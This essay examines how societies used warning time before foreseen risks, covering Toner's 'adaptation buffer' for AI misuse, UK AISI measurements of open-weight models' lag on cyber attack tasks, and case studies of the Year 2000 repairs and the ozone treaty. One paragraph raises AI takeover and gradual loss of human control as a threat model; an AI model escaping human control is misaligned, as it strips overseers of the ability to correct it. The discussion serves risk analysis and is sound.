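# How societies have used or wasted warning time before foreseen risks

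## What warning time is and how to tell whether it was used

Warning time is the interval between a credible warning of a harm and the date on which the harm could arrive. Many foreseen dangers have come with one. Programmers knew for years that computers would misread dates after 1999, chemists warned about gases that thin the ozone layer, and epidemiologists expected a new pandemic long before COVID-19. Britain and Germany each had eleven months between the Munich Agreement of 1938 and the start of the Second World War. Since 2019, several AI companies have held back or restricted a model because they feared misuse. Some of these intervals produced protection that worked, while others produced little. This matters for AI policy because a common argument for delaying a model is that people need time to prepare, and the delay achieves much less if they don't prepare.

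If forecasters announce on Monday morning that a river will reach the houses on a nearby street on Friday morning, the residents have four days of *warning time*. If the operator of a dam upstream then holds back part of the flow and delays the flood until Sunday, the two extra days are *bought time*, which is warning time that someone creates on purpose. A treaty, a border closure, a legal restriction or a postponed release can also create it. *Build time* runs from the decision to build a defence until that defence works. Here it is three days, because the residents need that long to fill sandbags and stack them into a wall. *Productive use* means turning warning time into protection that still works when the harm arrives. The wall counts if it is standing on Sunday, but not if the residents finish it on Thursday and take it apart on Saturday because the street is still dry.

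### How much of the time is usable

People rarely get to spend the whole interval building. Someone has to notice the warning and believe it, and someone with authority and money has to choose a response. A simple subtraction allows for both delays. It comes from no published source and serves only as a common yardstick for the cases in later sections:

*usable time = warning time − delay in recognising the warning − delay in deciding*

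A defence succeeds only if its build time fits into the usable time and if someone maintains it until the harm comes.

In a hypothetical case, a government has 24 months of warning but takes 6 to accept that the danger is real and another 6 to settle on a plan, leaving 12 to build a defence. A defence that takes 9 months to build would be ready 3 months early, but one that takes 18 would be 6 months late. Postponing the danger by 6 months would give the government enough time to build the slower defence. Halving the time spent on accepting the danger and planning would do the same without requiring any restrictions. If officials spent the 6 months gained by postponement on further deliberation, they would still have only 12 months to build.

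Both delays can be long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence about AI's effects on society takes time to collect and assess, while AI capabilities change quickly. Deciding can take longer still. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its consequences were common knowledge. It attributes such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and the difficulty of coordinating across borders.

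The maintenance condition is easy to underrate. A stock that loses 15% of its remaining usable items each year is down to 44% of its original size after five years and about 20% after ten ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$), so a government that buys the stock but doesn't maintain it is protected for only a few years. Keeping the stock level means replacing 15% of the original amount every year, which over a decade adds up to one and a half times the first purchase.

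The subtraction also treats every date as known, which is seldom realistic when an adversary is involved. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses probabilities instead. In one part of his model, a developer gives a new AI model to selected defenders some time before it publishes the model for everyone. The head start protects people only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release, and also before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute by some other route, such as theft or a rival's model. If defenders deploy at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and the window lasts $\tau$ years, the probability of success is

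$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Suppose defenders need two years on average ($\mu = 0.5$), adversaries need three months ($\lambda = 4$), and the window is one year. The chance of success is about 11%. An endless window would barely improve it, since the limit is one in nine. Cutting the defenders' average to about five months ($\mu = 2.5$) raises the chance to 38% with the same one-year window. In a case like this, building faster helps far more than a longer window.

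These rates are illustrations, not measurements. The calculation leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the selected defenders, which would lower the odds, and other defenders who find substitutes on their own, which would raise them. More generally, withholding a model slows only those who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A state agency may have several alternatives, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none. A restriction can therefore delay amateur criminals by a year and a well-funded opponent hardly at all, while also delaying the volunteer.

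### Four tests of use

Spending is the easiest thing to count, and the figures appear early, but they measure effort rather than protection. Agencies can spend money on the wrong defence or relabel programmes they would have run anyway, and sometimes the cheaper repair is better. For example, a street that buys three pumps but no fuel spends more than one that fills sandbags, but is less protected against a flood.

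Counting the capability that people built (laboratories, vaccine doses, trained staff, repaired systems) comes closer to measuring protection, but it can still be badly misleading. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023) describes an example. In October 2019, after two and a half years of work, a large group of preparedness experts published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and led in five of the six categories. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference on 26 February 2020. More than a million Americans later died of COVID-19. A country can have laboratories, plans and experts and still fail to use them quickly or together.

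The test closest to the definition of productive use is whether the protection worked when it was needed. But the result comes too late to correct anything, and if the harm never comes, there may be no result. Drills can substitute for the real event to the extent that they resemble it. Luck also distorts the result, because a weak wall can hold against a small flood and a sound one can fail against a flood twice as high as anyone forecast.

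None of this shows what would have happened without the preparations. Estimating that requires a comparison with similar places that did less, but no two places differ only in how they prepared. One may have a younger population, or the harm may have reached it later, when others had already learned how to respond. Preparations made for some people can also protect others. When a software company repairs a program for its careful customers, it ships the same version to the careless ones, who then seem to have lost nothing by waiting. Where the harm would affect the whole atmosphere, preventing it protects every place, so there is no unprotected place to use for comparison.

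### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention leaves little visible harm, so the warning looks mistaken afterwards. This is the preparedness paradox, which the economist Alex Tabarrok calls the prophet's paradox. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he gives the example of the captain of the Titanic, who is blamed for hitting the iceberg but would have received little credit for missing it. One critic of Tabarrok's work on pandemics had cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as a predicted disaster that never happened, but left out the treaty that helped prevent it.

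When an epidemic disease puts many of its victims in hospital and beds are few, the authorities have to keep infections very rare to stop hospitals from overflowing. At that level, as *Mechanics of pandemics* explains, most people do not know anyone who is ill, and the danger looks remote to them because the measures are working. Israeli health officials faced a similar problem in 2013, when they ran a polio vaccination campaign before anyone had fallen ill. One public health physician, quoted in *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, said that with successful eradication "you are shooting yourself in the leg" and that a single case would have made people much easier to persuade.

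People who believe the last alarm was exaggerated take longer to accept the next warning and longer to pay for a response, and both delays reduce the warning time left to act. Tabarrok adds that politicians gain more from handling an emergency than from avoiding one. He sees the same bias in British pandemic planning, which an official inquiry found had focused on coping with a disease instead of stopping its spread.

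Successful preparation and a false alarm both leave no visible harm, so anyone whose prediction fails can claim that preparation averted the disaster. The absence of harm after a warning therefore doesn't show whether the danger was real. Telling the two cases apart requires more specific evidence, such as unrepaired systems that failed, neighbours who did less and fared worse, or direct measurements of the danger as it grew and then shrank.

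### Adaptation and the adaptation buffer

In AI policy, the case for using warning time well starts from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues' distinction between adaptation and measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who can get them. *Adaptation* takes the spread of a capability as given and adjusts the rest of society so that the capability does less harm. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to spot the emails (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy). Adaptation is a repeated cycle of assessing the risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep that cycle going.

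A society's resilience also affects how much AI capability it can safely absorb. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can exceed the threshold of acceptable risk in one society but not in another. Resilience is hard to measure, partly because it can mean either keeping existing systems running or replacing them with better ones, a tension that the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes.

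Adaptation becomes urgent because a given level of AI performance gets cheap soon after it first appears. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more. Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, built a policy argument on this fact in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, securing model files and adding safeguards. Toner accepts their premise that AI may soon help such people attack power grids or make biological weapons. But she objects that a ban on a fixed capability has to cover more people every year,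 as weaker and cheaper hardware becomes sufficient. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Rules aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any given moment, avoid this problem because those systems still need enormous computing clusters.

Toner proposes using the time between a capability's appearance in leading AI models and its wide availability, rather than trying to hold the capability back indefinitely. During this limited period, which she calls the *adaptation buffer*, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective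 equipment. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. The buffer can be lengthened by modest restrictions that delay wide availability, such as keeping the newest models private for some months, and by better forecasts and tests that let preparations start sooner.

The buffer now looks short, at least for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and the developer can't recall, trail closed ones. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower end of the 2026 range comes from 70 short tasks, and the upper end from long simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would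 take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected network would have.

Other estimates are similar. Barry estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The result depends a good deal on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks of various abilities, *how far behind are open models* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held while the available models had become more capable. An open-weight model whose parameters came out in November matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

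The invented government above spent twelve months recognising the danger and deciding what to do. With a buffer of seven months, it would still be deliberating when the capability became free to download. Only defences that people can build in weeks, or that they began because of a forecast, would be ready in time.

Toner acknowledges that her argument could fail. She doubts society would cope if AI advanced very fast and several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Even a single threat could arrive before defences are ready. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find their security too hard to overhaul in time. She still prefers making the most of each buffer to restricting access.

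She also leaves out AI takeover, the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that societies have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of living with machines more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against a takeover. Bernardi and colleagues do extend their framework to a gradual loss of control, with measures such as requiring human oversight of high-stakes decisions, but they offer these as illustrations and do not claim that they would be enough.

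## How a fixed date drove the Year 2000 computer repairs

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) was a fault in how computers stored dates. The warning was unusually exact, because anyone who understood the fault could tell that many programs would start to go wrong when 1999 ended. Nobody could postpone the deadline. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, mostly in the last few years before it, and very little broke. People still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

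### The fault and its two main repairs

Many programs kept only the last two digits of a year, so 1999 became 99 and 2000 became 00. They worked out how much time had passed by subtraction. For a loan made in 1998 and checked in 1999, 99 − 98 gives one year, which is right. For a loan made in 1999 and checked in 2000, the calculation is

$$00-99=-99$$

and the result is minus 99 years instead of one. What happened next depended on the rest of the program. One might stop with an error, while another might drop the minus sign and charge 99 years of interest. Sorting by date also went wrong, since a record from 00 landed ahead of one from 99.

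*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes payroll software at Berlin's German Opera that treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. Thomas led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services for several years in the 1990s, so he is not a neutral witness. Some programs failed long before 2000 because they handled future expiry dates or very old people. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but subtracting the last two digits of her birth year, 1888, from those of 1992 gave an age of 4.

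Two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and a punched card had only 80 columns. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that programmers had expected the fault to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software. Many owners kept the old programs, and new programs often copied the old format so the two could exchange data.

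The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1999 = 1. This fixed the fault permanently, but programmers had to change every program, file and database that held a date, and any organisation that exchanged data with theirs had to make matching changes.

The cheaper repair, *windowing*, left two digits in the data and added a rule for guessing the century. With a pivot year of 20, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The loan calculation then works until the end of 2019, but on 1 January 2020 the program reads "20" as 1920 and the old fault returns. Windowing therefore postponed the fault, by about 20 years in this example. An article in The Conversation explains that other programmers put the pivot near 50, which moved the fault to the middle of the century. Linked systems also needed the same pivot,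 because otherwise one might read "35" as 2035 and the other as 1935. Thomas says nobody knows how many windowed systems are still running.

Some owners set the computer's clock back instead of repairing the program. The Senate committee said in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that most fixes outside the United States were temporary rollbacks of this kind.

### A slow start and a late surge

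A few organisations began early. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs by December 1996, after seven years of work that cost $30 million, according to a briefing for British parliamentarians that Thomas quotes. Most took far longer to react. Capers Jones, a former IBM manager, recalled in an oral history by Columbia Engineering that people at IBM knew about the problem early but he paid it little attention until the 1990s. A survey of 535 British organisations in May 1995 found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers, who generally controlled the budgets. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

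A US House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the problem in April 1996. In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide that divided the repair work into five phases. In the *awareness* phase, an agency's executives had to accept that the problem was theirs, appoint a manager and agree on a strategy. *Assessment* meant listing every system, working out what would happen if it failed, and deciding which ones to repair first. *Renovation* meant converting, replacing or retiring systems. In the *validation* phase, staff tested each repaired system alone and then together with the others. *Implementation* put the repaired systems into daily use, often alongside systems not yet repaired.

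GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998. But by the end of August 1997 only 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies had completed assessment, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. Assessment was slow partly because organisations didn't know what they owned. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had changed private copies of the software and then left the company. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

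Testing took the longest. GAO expected validation to need more than a year and over half the budget. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young 2000), an account by a manager of two such projects, put testing at 50% to 80% of all the effort. Changing old software can introduce new errors, and GAO estimated that formal tests catch only 80% to 90% of errors, leaving the rest to turn up in use. Agencies therefore also needed to run the repaired systems in ordinary operation for some months before the deadline.

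Most of the federal work came late. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) puts spending at about $72 million in fiscal year 1996, $830 million in 1997 and more than $2.7 billion in 1998. As the agencies found more work to do, their estimate of the total cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. Shortly before the date change, the White House's *11th Quarterly Report* put the total at $8.38 billion. The Senate committee's final report gives a later figure of $8.34 billion from the White House budget office, which means that more than half of the money was spent after fiscal 1998 ended in September. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review written after the event, shows that the share of the 24 agencies' most important systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999.

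Less than four years separated the first hearing from the deadline. An agency that started then and worked at the Stock Exchange's pace would have finished in 2003. The government shortened the repair time by assigning far more people and money at once, and by leaving less important systems until later. The 99.9% figure covers only systems that an agency had classed as critical to its mission. Agencies also postponed other technology projects, including improvements to computer security.

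### What pushed organisations to finish

Because the date was fixed, nobody could propose moving the deadline, which is a common way to avoid a decision. Managers could also count back from the date to set earlier targets. The White House's Office of Management and Budget moved its target for finished systems from November 1999 to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the new target, but the others still had nine months before the year 2000. Many companies likewise aimed to finish by December 1998.

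The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later told the General Accounting Office (GAO) that Y2K was much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, OMB said, and had needed no long-term research. GAO agreed that Y2K was unusual in these ways but thought other problems would also benefit from the same strong central leadership.

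Hardly anyone was working on the repairs in 1985, even though the date was just as fixed then. That changed in the second half of the 1990s because particular people came to expect blame or losses if their systems failed.

For companies, much of this pressure came from ownership, because a firm whose billing system stopped would lose its own money. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a study for the US Commerce Department, Brown and Campbell (1999) worked out how this incentive should vary. A firm with many competitors can't easily pass the cost of repairs on to customers, so it should spend enough to prevent large losses and accept some failures. Firms in concentrated markets should watch their rivals and copy them. Regulated companies and public agencies have strong reasons to fix everything, because they can usually pass costs on and a long failure would hurt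 many other people. The readiness reports that Brown and Campbell collected broadly fit this reasoning. Energy, finance, telecommunications and transport seemed best prepared, and schools, health care and small businesses least.

Owners act to prevent a loss only if they expect it, and many directors didn't expect one from Y2K. As late as February 1999 the Senate committee complained of a misconception in boardrooms that Y2K was "strictly a technical problem". Outsiders did much to correct this. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that their essential systems would keep working. Young recalls that some US companies started repairs only when directors learned that they could be personally liable, and that federal examiners had to force a few to act.

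Financial firms faced the closest supervision. In February 1997, senators on the banking committee began asking regulators about their preparations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, reminded listed companies and investment firms that fraud laws covered what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. Visa, the card network, found that about 10% of its card machines rejected cards expiring in 2000, and prepared monthly fines for banks that didn't fix the fault.

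Public reports put similar pressure on government agencies. The House subcommittee graded each one on a regular report card, and the Department of Energy said this got its senior managers' attention. OMB found that 4 of the 24 agencies were making too little progress, had concerns about 12 and was satisfied with 8. From 1998 it made the first two groups report every month, and the Vice President met the heads of agencies that were behind. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, told Nextgov for *Lessons learned* (2000) that the breakthrough came when managers realised they would have to answer for any programme that stopped.

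Congress also passed two laws. Companies had hesitated to tell each other which products had failed their tests, because customers might sue over a mistaken statement and cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited liability for good-faith statements and eased the antitrust worry. The Y2K Act of July 1999 set limits and procedures for lawsuits over Y2K failures, so that firms would repair faults instead of going to court. Limiting lawsuits could have weakened the fear of liability that had moved some directors to act, but the law came less than six months before the deadline, when most large organisations had committed their money.

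### What the repairs cost

Brown and Campbell estimated American spending, public and private, at about $100 billion, or $365 for every resident, peaking at around $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The Senate committee's final report also included higher estimates from two market research firms, International Data Corporation and Gartner, and one from a journalist at *Newsweek*.

| What the figure covers | Estimate | Who made it |
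|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | White House budget office |
| United States, public and private | about $100 billion | Brown and Campbell |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | *Newsweek* journalist |

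For Britain, Thomas gives the budgets of government programmes but no national total. Action 2000, the agency that publicised the problem, started with £1 million and later had £17 million, and the 1998 budget set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms. These sums exclude what companies and public bodies spent on their own repairs.

All the larger totals are rough. Even in the US government, 9 of the 24 main agencies told GAO that they had not tracked their Y2K costs separately from 1996 to 1998. Some of the money bought new computers that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway. But Brown and Campbell point out that the repairs took programmers and money away from more productive investments, because the US economy had little spare labour.

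### Faults in tests and failures in use

Tests before 2000 are the most direct evidence that the danger was real. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997. The security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving, and the clocks that recorded working hours failed, so the company couldn't have paid its staff. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

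Tests also showed that some fears were greatly exaggerated, especially about *embedded* chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and three of those had a fault. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, test results pointed to 0.001%. If the world had 7 billion such devices, as a British government report estimated for 1996, the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000.

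Hundreds of failures occurred after midnight, most of them brief. The US Defense Department lost the ability to process data from one of its satellite intelligence systems, and restored full operation on 3 January. Thomas attributes the failure to a faulty repair. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight US air traffic sites for about two hours. In South Korea, about 900 families lost their heating. The records are not always consistent. Thomas lists 15 reported shutdowns of nuclear reactors in four countries, while the Senate committee mentions only minor faults at American plants, in systems unrelated to safety.

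The most serious case in these accounts happened in Britain, where nine hospitals used a program called PathLAN to assess the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. From January 2000, it miscalculated the mothers' ages. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. No one discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

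The full number of failures is unknown because companies and governments had no reason to publicise them. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had reported several. The committee's own list may overcount, because it couldn't confirm that Y2K had caused every incident on it.

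### The dispute over whether the work was necessary

The economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that most organisations should "fix on failure", correcting faults only when they appeared. In *Y2K*, an essay written some 25 years later, he maintains that events proved him right. In 1999 many experts expected disaster in places that had done little to prepare, and they expected many small businesses to fail. Governments advised against travel to countries such as Italy and Russia. The predicted disasters and business failures did not happen. Quiggin made an exception for systems that depend critically on correct dates, and he agrees that engineers had to fix satellite navigation, but he objects to applying the same standard everywhere. As a board member of a government body that mainly wrote reports, he was advised to check even the microwave ovens.

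His prediction deserves some credit because he made it in advance and gave a reason. Many programs processed dates in 2000 well before the year began, and by late 1999 this had caused no serious incidents. Brown and Campbell had similar evidence from surveys, which suggested that most US firms had already had Y2K failures and had dealt with them quickly. Other forecasters did much worse. Computerworld reported that one analyst told a hearing to expect $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide.

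Defenders of the repairs reply that the places Quiggin mentions were never really unprotected, because software companies sent everyone the same corrected versions. Late starters also learned from others' mistakes. Thomas reports that repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that the price eventually fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. Young, however, remembers disappointing tools and contractors whose prices kept climbing in the American market. Both rely on professional experience rather than a survey of prices.

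Several of the supposedly idle countries also did a lot of work at the last moment. About 120 countries sent delegates to the United Nations' first meeting of national coordinators in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the US effort, thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all had a serious programme by then. The Senate committee believes it underestimated the repairs made in the final two months. It also says multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare, and many operators switched to manual control or kept extra staff on duty overnight.

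Finally, many late starters had less to lose. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations, used telephone lines as a rough measure of a country's dependence on digital systems. Thomas quotes figures that put 1999 spending at about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The gap per line is still large, but it is much smaller than the gap in total spending, which was $34 billion in the United States and $100 million in Venezuela.

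Two other common defences are weaker. Koskinen argued in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet date change was a sign of successful work. Because of the preparedness paradox, however, a quiet date change would be expected whether the repairs prevented failures or were unnecessary. Congressman Stephen Horn, quoted in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), reasoned that company boards would never have allowed such sums to be wasted. But boards that copy their rivals can all overspend together. Some suppliers also refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that they could sell a replacement.

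A better comparison is between users of the same product who installed the repair and those who didn't. After the date change, contractors for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Officials traced most of them to health-care providers that had not upgraded their systems. Shops that hadn't installed a free update to their payment software charged customers twice. The unrepaired fault did cause failures, but in these cases they were cheap to fix, much as Quiggin expected.

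Fixing on failure therefore works when someone notices the error at once and can reverse it, as with a bill dated 1900. The PathLAN error met neither condition. The approach also needs enough programmers to repair whatever fails. They were plentiful in January 2000 because few systems had failed and companies had kept staff on standby. If large organisations had all waited, their systems would have failed within days of each other, and they would have competed for the same experts. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems commented below Quiggin's essay that medical samples perish, so even a short failure across many instruments could have harmed patients.

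The experience of small firms, schools and late-starting countries shows that organisations with few critical dates could get by with little work of their own, provided that others repaired the software they shared. It doesn't show what would have happened without any repairs, because no large, heavily computerised country tried that. Test results strongly support repairing the computers used by banks, power stations, hospitals and benefit systems. The case for checking every office device was weak, and nobody has measured how much of the total spending went on such checks. Quiggin complains that almost no serious research has compared the costs and benefits. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's response also found surprisingly little analysis after January 2000, and suggests that the lack of disasters discouraged it.

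### Benefits beyond the date fault

One of the few later studies, Anderson and colleagues' (2006) article in *Management Science*, found that firms which had invested heavily in information technology before 2000 were better placed to profit from electronic commerce afterwards than firms which had invested less, according to the National Academies' summary. This is an association, and well-managed firms might have both spent more and done better for other reasons. The finding also concerns investment in new technology, so it doesn't show that a company gained anything from correcting two-digit years in an old program.

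Other benefits are widely reported but harder to quantify. Many organisations made their first complete list of the computers and programs they owned, and wrote documentation for software that had none. Some set up their first proper testing facilities or plans for working through a power cut. The US Postal Service completely rebuilt its information systems.

Many of the bodies that coordinated the repairs closed once the date had passed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. In September, GAO warned that the US government had not kept up the same focused leadership for its other computer problems, and asked Congress to consider creating a permanent chief information officer. OMB opposed the idea, saying that one of its own officials already had the necessary authority.

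## How the ozone treaty tightened limits as substitutes arrived

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Thirteen years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required them only to halve their CFC use. By 1992 they had agreed to end it, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Unlike the Year 2000 programmers, companies and governments had no fixed date to work towards, and they made little progress in about five of the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty.

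### Why early action mattered

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to breathe and impossible to set alight. It also means that they survive long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

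$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. A ring of strong winds traps very cold air there in winter, and clouds form in which chlorine and bromine become far more destructive, according to NOAA (2026), the US government's atmospheric agency.

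CFC-12, once the standard gas in refrigerators, stays in the air for about 100 years on average. The share of a release that remains after $t$ years is roughly $e^{-t/100}$, so about 65% of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1983 is still in the air.

The long lifetimes of CFCs also limit what moderate cuts can achieve. In the mid-1980s, each year's emissions of CFC-12 added about 5% to the amount already in the air, while about 1% broke down, so the total grew by about 4% a year. Halving emissions would still have left it growing by about 1.5% a year. Countries would have had to cut emissions by about 80% just to hold the gas at its existing level. Anyone who waited for visible damage would therefore have had to live with it for decades.

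### The first response, 1974 to 1978

In 1972 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, invited other manufacturers to a meeting to discuss where their gases ended up. Nineteen companies later funded at least $20 million of research. But nobody identified a danger until June 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published their theory in *Nature*.

DuPont's reaction was mixed. *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy* (1997) describes a new chairman, Irving Shapiro, who thought the chemical industry's habit of resisting environmental laws was counterproductive and wanted to work with government. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes a July 1975 trade magazine in which the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont also publicly promised to stop producing CFCs if evidence showed they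 were harming the ozone layer, but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Spray cans were the first use of CFCs to be cut because they were the easiest to replace. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper, or to pumps and roll-on sticks. In 1975 the household products maker SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, according to *Ozone Protection*, a timeline by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Aerosols had accounted for about half of American CFC use, so four years after the warning the largest consumer of CFCs had cut much of its use.

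The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foam or solvents. Those uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s their growth had offset most of the fall in world production.

### The stall of the early 1980s

DuPont started looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. In a position statement in *Environmental Conservation*, DuPont (1986) reported that it had identified several compounds that met its environmental safety criteria and had the right physical properties for some but not all existing uses. It released these findings in 1980, then cut the programme back and resumed it only around 1986.

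Greenpeace claims that DuPont suspended its work on substitutes once Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, because it no longer expected regulation. DuPont said that the substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs and that nobody would have bought them. Both accounts can be true, since customers would pay more only if a rule took the cheaper product away. EPA had proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs in October 1980. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that opposed the limits, and the agency let the proposal lapse under Reagan.

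The science also seemed to become less alarming. In a 1976 report, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the estimate to 16.5% in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984 after chemists revised the reaction rates in their models. None of these models included the reactions on polar clouds that were already destroying ozone over Antarctica.

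In 1979 DuPont correctly pointed out that no one had detected any ozone depletion, though it had probably begun long before. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, estimated when scientists with today's satellites could first have detected it. They ran a climate model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to estimate how much ozone varies naturally, then looked for the year in which the decline clearly exceeded that variation. In the upper stratosphere over the tropics, that year was 1957. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that came into wide use before CFCs did. By 1974 the loss would have been detectable across nearly the whole upper stratosphere, and by 1976 in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica.

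No such satellites existed then. Instruments on the ground could measure the total amount of ozone overhead, but it changed too little in the 1950s to stand out. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring could have shortened the argument considerably. It also means that Molina and Rowland's warning came after the damage had started, though in time to prevent a much larger loss.

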